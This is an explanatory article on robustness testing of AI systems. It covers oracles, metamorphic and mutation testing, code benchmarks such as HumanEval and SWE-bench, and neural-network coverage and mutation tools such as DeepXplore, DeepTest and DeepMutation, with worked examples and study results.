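# Robustness testing of AI systems: from neural networks and code models to LLM agents

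## The software testing ideas behind robustness tests

Robustness testing makes controlled changes to an AI system, its inputs or its surroundings, and checks whether the system's behaviour changes only where it should. Most of the methods come from software engineering, where testers developed them between the 1970s and the 1990s for ordinary programs such as compilers and numerical routines. From about 2017 researchers applied them to neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data rather than on rules a programmer wrote. They then applied them to models that read and write code, and in 2025 and 2026 to agents, which use software tools over many steps.

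Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving correctly when someone alters its inputs or surroundings. Accuracy, the share of right answers on a fixed test set, does not establish it. Two image classifiers could each label 95 of 100 photographs correctly but perform quite differently on the same photographs in dimmer light. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) list correctness and robustness as separate properties in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers. They also point out that test data usually do not fully represent future data, and that tests on stored data miss conditions such as data loss and delayed calls.

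### Deciding whether an output is right

Altering an input is easy, but deciding whether the new output is correct can be much harder. Testers call the means of deciding a test oracle. It may be a known answer, a rule, or a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected value). Often no oracle exists, which is known as the test oracle problem, because people write many programs to find answers that nobody has yet.

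An oracle can also be wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both, so testers work with partial ones.

Differential testing obtains a partial oracle by running several programs that should do the same job and comparing their outputs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL used it on C compilers. They generated random C programs and ran each one through several compilers. If the results differed, or a compiler crashed or ran forever, they had a candidate bug. Strings of random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so the team worked up through seven levels of input, ending with programs that obey the C standard and resemble real code.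 Some of the faults they found were very simple. One compiler crashed on the constant 1E1000, and another could not read a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros.

A disagreement between compilers does not prove a bug, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and two different results can both be right. Agreement also proves little, since all the compilers could be wrong. Cuoq (2013), in *The problem with differential testing*, looked for examples of this in the rounding of floating-point numbers.

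Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester runs it on related inputs and checks a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs must relate. Take a routine that computes sines. Few people know sin(28°) to ten decimal places, but it must equal sin(152°), because sin(x) = sin(180° − x) for every angle. If the routine returns clearly different numbers for the two, beyond what rounding explains, it has a fault, and the tester never needed to know either value. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication:

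R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the function under test. Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation R_in, the outputs must satisfy R_out. For the sine routine, R_in is x₂ = 180° − x₁ and R_out is f(x₁) = f(x₂).

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method with the observation that testers study the tests that fail and discard the ones that pass, although passing tests also hold information. One of its examples is a search routine that repeatedly halves a sorted list but mistakenly skips an element each time it moves to the upper half. On the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it still finds 25 in sixth place, so that test passes. Searching next for the two neighbours of 25 exposes the fault, because the routine misses both. Another example has no practical oracle, because nobody can easily confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest.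 But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, and the distances from x to any stop on the route and from that stop to y must add up to the total.

A metamorphic relation is a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness, as noted in *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing systems that learn by trial and error. For example, a sine routine that returns 0 for every angle satisfies sin(x) = sin(180° − x). It also satisfies the two relations in *PSALM* (2025), a paper on choosing inputs for metamorphic tests: sin(−x) = −sin(x) and sin(x + y) = sin(x)sin(90° − y) + sin(y)sin(90° − x). Adding relations therefore helps only if the new ones rule out faults that the existing ones miss.

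When the inputs are ordinary language, the relation itself may not hold. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The program should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. But an automatic rewording can change the meaning of a sentence, and then a different label is not a fault. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% on average were real faults.

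### Mutation testing

Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, looks for gaps in a program's tests, whereas the methods so far look for faults in the program itself. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one deliberate change. The rule that produces a mutant, such as "replace plus with minus", is a mutation operator. The tester then runs the unchanged test suite on every mutant. If a test passes on the original and fails on the mutant, the suite has killed that mutant. The share of mutants killed is the suite's mutation score.

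Suppose a library lends books free for seven days and charges 2 for each day after that:

```
def late_fee(days):
    if days > 7:
        return (days - 7) * 2
    return 0
```

The test suite has two tests: the fee for 3 days must be 0, and the fee for 9 days must be 4. Four mutants give these results:

| Change to the function | Fee for 3 days | Fee for 9 days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | both tests pass |
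| `-` becomes `+` | 0 | 32 | killed |
| `>` becomes `<` | −8 | 0 | killed |
| `*` becomes `+` | 0 | 4 | survives |
| `>` becomes `>=` | 0 | 4 | survives |

The mutant that adds instead of multiplying survives because at nine days the function works with 2 and 2, and 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. Both tests would also pass if a programmer had made this mistake, so the test suite is missing a test. A test that checks that ten days cost 6 kills the mutant, which returns 5.

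No test can kill the mutant with `>=`. It takes a different path only at exactly seven days, where it computes (7 − 7) × 2 = 0, the same fee as the original. A mutant that always behaves like the original program is called an equivalent mutant. The two-test suite scores 2 out of 4 (50%) if this mutant is counted and 2 out of 3 (about 67%) if it is left out. Adding the third test raises these scores to 75% and 100%, so a tester who overlooks the equivalence will keep looking for a test that cannot exist. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) gives the usual definition of the mutation score, which leaves equivalent mutants out.

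The equivalence is easy to spot in a four-line function, but no automatic method can detect it for every program. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, proved that a procedure that always found test data to kill every non-equivalent mutant could also decide whether two programs are equivalent, a problem that is undecidable for most programming languages of interest.

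The method relies on two assumptions to connect swapping one operator to real bugs, which can be large and tangled. The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, which Budd and colleagues state as the assumption that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one. The second is the coupling effect. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) claim only that, in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones.

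Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for a narrow class of programs called decision tables, which list combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions that follow from each. Under several restrictions, tests that kill every mutant with one changed entry also distinguish the table from every non-equivalent table with the same conditions and actions. One restriction is that no two rules prescribe the same actions. The result fails without it, and the paper gives two tables that behave differently but agree on eight inputs that kill all the mutants of one of them. For everyday software, the support is empirical. Panichella and Liem cite earlier studies that found that mutants are valid substitutes for real faults, but doubt that either assumption carries over easily to neural networks.

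### Altering the input and altering the system

The word "mutation" also covers changes to inputs, which testers use to judge the system that receives them. In the library example, a tester might change 9 days to 10 in a call to the function, and a wrong fee would count against the function. Testers usually use mutants, which are altered versions of the system itself, to judge a test suite. If a tester replaces `*` with `+` inside the function and every test still passes, that counts against the tests.

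Confusing the two can make a good result look bad, or a bad one look good. An answer should stay the same when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning, but test results should change when a tester damages a program, unless the mutant is equivalent. Researchers have since made mutants of neural networks and agents, also to judge tests.

### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by choosing one token after another, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Zheng and colleagues note that answers can differ even when the model always takes the most probable token, because of details of the software and hardware. A sine routine that gives conflicting answers to related questions has a fault, but a language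 model's answers may conflict only because its output varies between runs.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop of calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. To repair a bug, a coding agent might search a project for a function name, open a file, edit it, run the program and read the error message before trying again. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, instructions and loop. The same scaffold can be used with different models, so a score belongs to a combination of model and scaffold. For example, *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), a study of 212 entries on two public rankings of coding systems, reports that the scaffold SWE-agent was entered once with GPT-4 and again with GPT-4o.

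### How code benchmarks grade

Unlike most text, code can be tested by running it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to build HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, such as add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The model writes the rest, and the grader runs unit tests on it, with an average of 7.7 per problem. Comparing the answer's text with a reference solution is unreliable because different programs can do the same job. The team found that incorrect programs often had higher text-overlap scores than correct ones.

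HumanEval's usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts for each problem, count the c attempts that pass, and average this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts failed. With 10 attempts, 3 of which pass, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

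HumanEval's seven or eight tests per problem make a weak oracle. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a version with many more tests, which lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3%. Some programs had passed the original tests despite being wrong, like the mutant that adds instead of multiplying.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on whole software projects rather than single functions. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub. They kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. The model receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the repair, on average 438,000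 lines of code, and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change.

The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, neither of which the model sees. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the patched code, which checks the repair. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and must still pass, which checks that the patch broke nothing else; the median task has 51 of these. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unresolved, and *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial repair counts the same as no valid patch. A system's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. In 2023 the best model's rate was 1.96%. By February 2026 the best rate was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for fairness.

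The checking missed some flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole set. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a working repair under any other name fails. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs rather than reject working ones.

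Even with better tests, models could still pass by recalling repairs from their training data. The SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which model developers also use for training. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could give the new line of code and its position in the file from a task's identification number alone.

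## Generated test inputs and neuron coverage, from 2017

People wrote or collected the tests in HumanEval and SWE-bench. In 2017 researchers began to generate test inputs for neural networks automatically, mostly for networks that label images or steer cars. A generator needs some guide to which inputs are worth trying, and for ordinary programs this is usually code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. In the library example, a suite that only checks the fee for 3 days never runs the line that multiplies by 2, so it cannot catch a fault in that line.

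Code coverage reveals little about a neural network. A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The code for this arithmetic is short and runs in the same way for every input. The weights, which are learned in training, determine whether the network classifies a picture as a car or a face. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured code coverage on 15 networks and found that ten randomly chosen inputs reached 100% on every one.

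### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of test inputs T is the share of neurons that at least one input activates:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of all neurons and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. Take a network with four neurons and a test set of two images:

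| Neuron | Output on image 1 | Output on image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0, image 1 activates A and B, for 50% coverage, and adding image 2 raises coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, the same two images activate only A and C, so coverage is 50%. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold.

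The measure is based on the idea that each neuron tends to respond to some feature of the input, so an unused neuron points to untested behaviour. In one check on a digit-reading network, two images of the same digit each activated about 84 neurons and had about 74 in common, while images of different digits had about 46 in common. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a network that tells faces from cars and mistakes a clown for a car because of the red nose, which ordinary test photographs rarely contain. However, tests can cover both the "nose" neuron and the "red" neuron without a picture of a clown, because an ordinary face would activate the first and a red car the second.

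### How DeepXplore finds disagreements

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, uses differential testing as its oracle. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and it searches for inputs on which they disagree:

1. Take a seed input to which all the networks give the same label c, such as a photograph that they all label "car".
2. Pick one network, j, at random. Also pick a neuron n that no test input has activated so far.
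3. Calculate how a small change to each part of the input, such as each pixel, would affect the objective below. The list of these effects is the gradient.
4. Change the input a little in the direction that raises the objective, within limits that keep it realistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, with a fresh choice of unused neuron each time, until network j gives a different label from the others. Save that input and go on to the next seed, until coverage reaches a chosen target.

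The objective is

J(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c, and fₙ(x) is the output of the unused neuron. Suppose three networks give "car" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the third network is the chosen one, and λ₁ is 1. The first two parts of the objective come to 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.8. If a slightly darker image lowers the third probability to 0.3 without changing the others, they come to 1.4. The last part rewards activating the unused neuron, and λ₂ scales that reward. Training uses almost the same calculation but holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights.

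Without limits, this search could produce images that no camera would produce. The tool could therefore change an image only by brightening or darkening all of it, covering one rectangle, or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. It could add entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, but could not remove any, so that the app would still work.

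Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), general photographs (ImageNet), frames from driving videos, PDF files and Android apps. The networks for the last two had to detect malicious files. Starting from 2,000 seeds, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, and took about a second on average to find each one on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

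With a threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs covered 26% to 33% of the neurons in the digit networks but at most 1.5% in the ImageNet networks. All 10,000 MNIST test images covered 58% to 84%. For the same number of inputs, DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test images did and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to cause a wrong answer.

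It is less clear that coverage helped to find errors. Pei and colleagues ran the digit search three times with the coverage term and three times without it. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. But the generated images were 7% to 30% further from their seeds. Pei and colleagues count this as greater diversity, although two images can both be far from the seed and still fail for the same reason.

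Differential testing has the same gaps for neural networks as for compilers. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) found missed errors and false alarms, and noted that the same experts may build several networks and repeat their mistakes. Differential testing also has trouble telling very similar networks apart. When the training sets of two digit-recognition networks differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement between the networks within 1,000 steps.

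### DeepTest: rain, blur and rotation

A metamorphic relation removes the need for a second network. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used such relations to test networks that take a picture of the road and return a steering angle. If the picture becomes a little darker or foggier, the road still bends the same way, so the angle should hardly change.

DeepTest alters images in nine ways: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing (slanting the picture), rotation, blur, fog and rain. A guided search combines two random changes at a time, keeps the new image if it activates neurons that earlier images did not, and gives priority to changes that have already worked. On one part of a driving network, 100 original images activated 46% of the neurons. Adding 7,000 images with single changes raised this to 75%, whereas the guided search reached 88% with only 254 new images.

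Demanding exactly the same angle would produce many false alarms, because a car can safely steer slightly differently. Tian and colleagues therefore allow an error in proportion to the network's usual one:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

θ̂ᵢ is the human-labelled angle for the original image i, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's average squared error on unaltered images. With λ = 5, the network may be off by √5, or about 2.2, times its typical error before the tool reports a fault. In this form the relation still needs a human label for each original image, but one label serves for all the altered copies.

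A large rotation can change the correct angle. The tool therefore counts violations for the simple changes only if the change leaves the network's average error close to its usual level. This removes false alarms, but it also discards any change that consistently makes the network perform badly.

Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving contest run by the online school Udacity. With λ = 5, they counted 6,339 errors and manually judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The total depends heavily on λ. Rain produced 6,133 errors at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10. One network's failures in fog account for 4,112 of the 6,339 errors, so the total mostly reflects a single weakness. Retraining one network with foggy and rainy images reduced its average squared error on new foggy images from 0.18 to 0.10.

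The fog and rain came from Photoshop filters. The review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the objection that such filters cannot simulate complex weather. Tian and colleagues accept that the images may not match real conditions exactly, because the sun's position and the size of raindrops vary.

### DeepGauge: finer criteria

Neuron coverage treats a neuron as either on or off. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaced this with five finer criteria. Three of them use the range between the lowest and highest output each neuron produces on the training data. Test inputs that resemble the training data should mostly produce outputs within this range, and the paper calls outputs beyond it corner cases.

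| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divide each neuron's training range into k equal sections; the share of all sections that the tests reach |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Each neuron has one region below its range and one above; the share of these regions that the tests reach |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | The share of neurons that the tests push above their range |
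| Top-k neuron coverage | The share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test |
| Top-k neuron patterns | The number of different combinations of most active neurons, taken across all layers |

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and k is 5. Test outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 fall into two of the five sections, so the neuron's k-multisection coverage is 40%. A test output of 12 would not change that figure, but it would count towards boundary coverage and strong activation coverage.

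Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial examples to the 10,000 MNIST test images to see whether inputs that expose errors affect coverage under the criteria. In LeNet-4, a small digit network, one type of adversarial example raised k-multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% (with k = 10,000), boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects. But the combined test set was twice as large as the original, and adding ordinary images could have raised coverage too.

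### Whether coverage tracks errors

Critics first pointed out that tests can easily reach full neuron coverage. Sekhon and Fleming cite experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%. In their own runs on LeNet-1, an even smaller digit network, two inputs reached 100% with a threshold of 0. The researchers kept finding errors long after that, which a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed.

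A higher threshold makes full coverage harder to reach, but no value is an obvious choice. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured LeNet-1's coverage on the standard MNIST test images. It was 100% at a threshold of 0, 62% at 0.2, 31% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75. For ResNet20, a larger image network, coverage was still 99% at 0.5 but fell to 14% at 0.75. *DeepXplore* used a threshold of 0.75 in its comparison with code coverage and 0 in its searches for disagreements.

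Even a coverage measure that is hard to max out is useful only if higher values go with more errors found. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) first examined the effect of test set size. On an image network, 5,000 ordinary images gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%. The increase that Ma and colleagues saw could therefore have come from the larger test set alone.

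The main experiment compared test sets of the same size. For nine pairs of datasets and networks, covering images, driving and speech, the researchers built sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They built 500 sets for each size and each method of making adversarial inputs, then calculated the Spearman correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is 1 when both measures rank the sets in the same order. If coverage tracked the power to expose errors, the correlations should have been clearly positive.

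They mostly were not. The table shows five of the 29 combinations of network and adversarial method, for sets of 1,000 inputs. Its last column shows surprise coverage, which is a different kind of measure.

| Network and task | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong activation | Surprise (likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
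| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Dave, driving in altered light | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The study calls a correlation of 0.4 or more moderate. Neuron coverage reached this in none of the 29 combinations, k-multisection coverage in one, and strong activation coverage, the best of the neuron-based measures, in five. According to Chen and colleagues, this is because adversarial inputs are spread across the same regions as ordinary ones, so these measures cannot distinguish the two.

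Surprise coverage compares the network's internal activity on a test input with its activity on the training data. The likelihood version estimates how probable the new activity is, given the training data, then measures how much of the range from unsurprising to very surprising the tests cover. It had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine networks, but this result depended heavily on an upper limit the tester chooses, beyond which inputs count as irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues lowered this limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation for LeNet-5 fell from 0.91 to −0.21, and most of the others they rechecked also turned negative.

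Adversarial inputs also cause an unusual kind of error, so the researchers repeated the test with only ordinary images. No coverage measure correlated even moderately with the network's error rate. This result is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because many of the networks made few mistakes on ordinary images and error rates hardly differed between the image sets.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested whether coverage helps to improve a network, repeating and extending an earlier study by Yan and colleagues. They used DeepHunter, a tool that randomly rotates, blurs or otherwise changes images and selects those that raise coverage. They added the misclassified ones to the training data in growing batches, retrained the network and measured its quality, for example its error rate on adversarial inputs.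 Quality did not rise steadily with coverage. They then compared networks retrained on images that raised coverage with networks retrained on images that did not, and found no significant difference on any of 11 measures.

The same study provides the best evidence in favour of coverage-driven tools. Methods that follow the gradient straight towards a wrong answer exposed more failures than DeepHunter, but retraining on their inputs did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found, and on average made them slightly worse. A tester who used only gradient methods would have missed a class of errors. However, it is doubtful that coverage explains this result. DeepHunter also differs from the gradient methods in how it changes images, and Yang and colleagues had already found that images that raised coverage were no better for retraining than the rest.

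Supporters of coverage also tried to improve the measure. Sekhon and Fleming proposed counting combinations of two neurons in one layer and one in the next, which addresses the clown problem. In the digit networks, ten random inputs covered only 8.9% of these combinations, and 550 generated inputs covered 31%. These results show that the criterion is harder to satisfy, but not that satisfying it finds more errors. Usman and colleagues argued that the best criterion may differ between networks and tasks, and that testers should record how many inputs activate each neuron. Nearly every input uses nearly every neuron to some degree, so a single activation may be too little to expose a fault. They also adapted a tool to measure modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter criterion from safety-critical software. In a neural network, this criterion requires tests showing that each neuron affects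 each neuron in the next layer while the others in its own layer stay unchanged.

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured neuron coverage in ten networks with 5 to 54 layers, again on small digits and photographs. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage rose with depth in the LeNet family, from 24% to 67%, but fell in the VGG family of image networks, from 48% to 42%. The deepest network had almost 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.3 and 20% at 0.9. A coverage target such as 80% would therefore mean something different for each network. The experiments relate coverage to depth, settings and dataset size but not to errors found, so they do not answer the negative results of 2020 and 2022. DeepMutation, introduced in 2018, gives testers a more direct way to check whether their test data can expose faults, by deliberately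 putting faults into the network.

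## Mutating neural networks to judge their test data

Mutation testing judges a neural network's test data by deliberately damaging the network. If a damaged digit-reading network still labels every test image correctly, the images do not exercise whatever the damage affected. Two teams developed this approach in parallel in 2018. One team built MuNN, which changes trained networks. According to Panichella and Liem, its five operators delete or replace neurons, weights, biases (constants that neurons add to their sums) and activation functions (functions that neurons apply to those sums).

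The other team, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), wrote *DeepMutation*. Some of them had also worked on DeepGauge. They reasoned that a fault can enter before training, through the data or the training program, or afterwards. Eight of their 16 operators therefore act before training, and the tool has to retrain the network to produce each of these source-level mutants.

| Source-level operator | Change | Mistake it resembles |
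|---|---|---|
| Data repetition | Duplicate some training examples | Collecting the same image from two sources |
| Label error | Give some examples a wrong label | Mislabelling |
| Data missing | Remove some examples | Accidental deletion |
| Data shuffle | Change the order of the examples | Forgetting that order affects training |
| Noise perturbation | Add random noise to some examples | Photographing through rain or dust |
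| Layer removal | Delete a layer | Losing a line of code |
| Layer addition | Add a layer | Duplicating a line of code |
| Activation function removal | Remove a layer's activation functions | Forgetting a line of code |

The five data operators can act on the whole training set or on one class, for example by mislabelling only sevens. Ma and colleagues did not apply ordinary mutation tools to the training program, because even a slight change to such code often makes it crash or train so badly that the problem is obvious without a test set.

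The eight model-level operators change a trained network directly, which takes far less time. One replaces a weight with a random value that is usually close to the old one. Another shuffles the weights on a neuron's incoming connections. Three more block a neuron's output, swap two neurons in the same layer, or flip the sign of a neuron's sum before its activation function. With the common activation function that turns negative sums into 0, a neuron with a sum of 3 would output 0 instead of 3, and one with a sum of −2 would output 2 instead of 0. The last three operators deactivate a layer, add one, or remove its activation functions.

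### Counting killed classes

DeepMutation runs the test set on the original network, keeps only the inputs that the network labels correctly, and runs those on every mutant. Under the classical rule, a single wrong label kills a mutant, which works poorly with thousands of test inputs. If a mutant mislabels one input in 200 at random, a set of 100 inputs has a 39% chance of killing it, and a set of 1,000 has a chance of over 99%. Almost any large test set would therefore score close to 100%, whatever its quality.

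Ma and colleagues count classes instead. A test set kills class c of a mutant if at least one input that the original network correctly labels c gets a different label from the mutant. The score is

Score = Σₘ |KilledClasses(T, m)| / (|M| × |C|)

Here T is the set of retained test inputs, M is the set of mutants and C is the set of classes. If the test set kills three classes of one mutant of a ten-class network and five classes of another, the score for the two mutants is (3 + 5) / (2 × 10) = 0.40. The classical score would be 2/2 = 1.0, because the test set exposes both mutants.

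The new score leaves more room for differences, though sometimes not much. Ma and colleagues report how much each class contributes to the score for the full test sets of three networks, using model-level mutants. These contributions add up to about 85%, 56% and 90%. The score also treats one wrong image in a class the same as 500, so it counts the classes in which a mutant fails and ignores how often it fails in each.

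### Results on digits and photographs

The experiments used two networks trained on MNIST to recognize digits and one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and airplanes. The data operators altered 1% of the training data, and the weight and neuron operators altered 1% of the weights or neurons. Ma and colleagues discarded mutants that mislabelled more than 20% of the retained inputs, because they differed too obviously from the original.

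The researchers had no independent measure of a test set's quality, so they built sets that should differ in quality. Balanced sets drew equally on all ten classes, while lopsided sets drew about 80% of their images from one class. The table shows the average share of images that the mutants mislabelled in sets of 1,000 drawn from the test data.

| Network | Source-level mutants, balanced | Source-level mutants, lopsided | Model-level mutants, balanced | Model-level mutants, lopsided |
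|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 0.23% | 0.17% | 4.38% | 4.06% |
| B (MNIST) | 0.66% | 0.21% | 1.55% | 1.47% |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 17.20% | 13.44% | 11.48% | 9.00% |

The balanced sets also had the higher mutation score in every comparison. This is weak support for the score, because it counts classes, which almost guarantees that balanced sets score higher. A lopsided set of 1,000 images has about 22 images of each minor class, compared with 100 in a balanced set. The experiment did not test whether a set with a higher score finds more real faults.

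A larger set was not always better. On the photograph network, 5,000 balanced images from the training data produced an average error rate of 3.84% on the source-level mutants, compared with 17.20% for 1,000 test images. The network had labelled 97.1% of its training images correctly but only 78.3% of its test images, so it probably classified many of those test images correctly by only a narrow margin.

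Ma and colleagues also suggest using the score to find weak spots in a test set. On network A, images of the digit 3 killed their class in 62.5% of the mutants, the lowest figure of any digit, compared with 97.2% for images of the digit 8. They conclude that the test set needs better images of 3. But the network may recognise 3s more robustly than 8s, in which case new images would not help much.

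### When retraining alone changes the answers

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two networks trained with the same code and data end up with different weights and disagree on some inputs. If the original labels an image correctly and a retrained mutant does not, the cause may be this randomness rather than the deliberate fault. Ma and colleagues fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices, and trained the source-level mutants in a way that gives the same result every time. This makes an experiment repeatable, but a different seed could still give a different verdict.

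Mutants made without retraining vary too. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used DeepMutation++, a later version of the tool, to make two mutants of the same digit-recognition network with the sign-flipping operator. The operator picks neurons at random, and the mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. When the researchers instead made one mutant from each of two networks trained with the same code, the difference was 63 points.

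In 2020 Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing groups of networks instead of single ones. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the original network 20 times.
2. Train the mutant 20 times, with the same fault each time.
3. Measure the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test set.
4. Count the mutant as killed only if the difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and its effect size is not negligible.

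The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the fault had no effect. With enough retraining, even a tiny difference becomes significant, so the second condition requires the difference to be large as well. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical spread within a group. Later tools require d to be at least 0.5. Suppose the originals get 95 of 100 images right on average, the mutants get 93, and results within each group typically vary by 2 images. Then d = (95 − 93) / 2 = 1. With 20 networks in each group, this difference is also significant, so the test set kills the mutant.

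Jahangirova and Tonella also compared the mutation score with neuron coverage and surprise coverage. According to Riccio and colleagues, the mutation score was better at distinguishing strong test sets from weak ones.

### DeepCrime and faults that developers make

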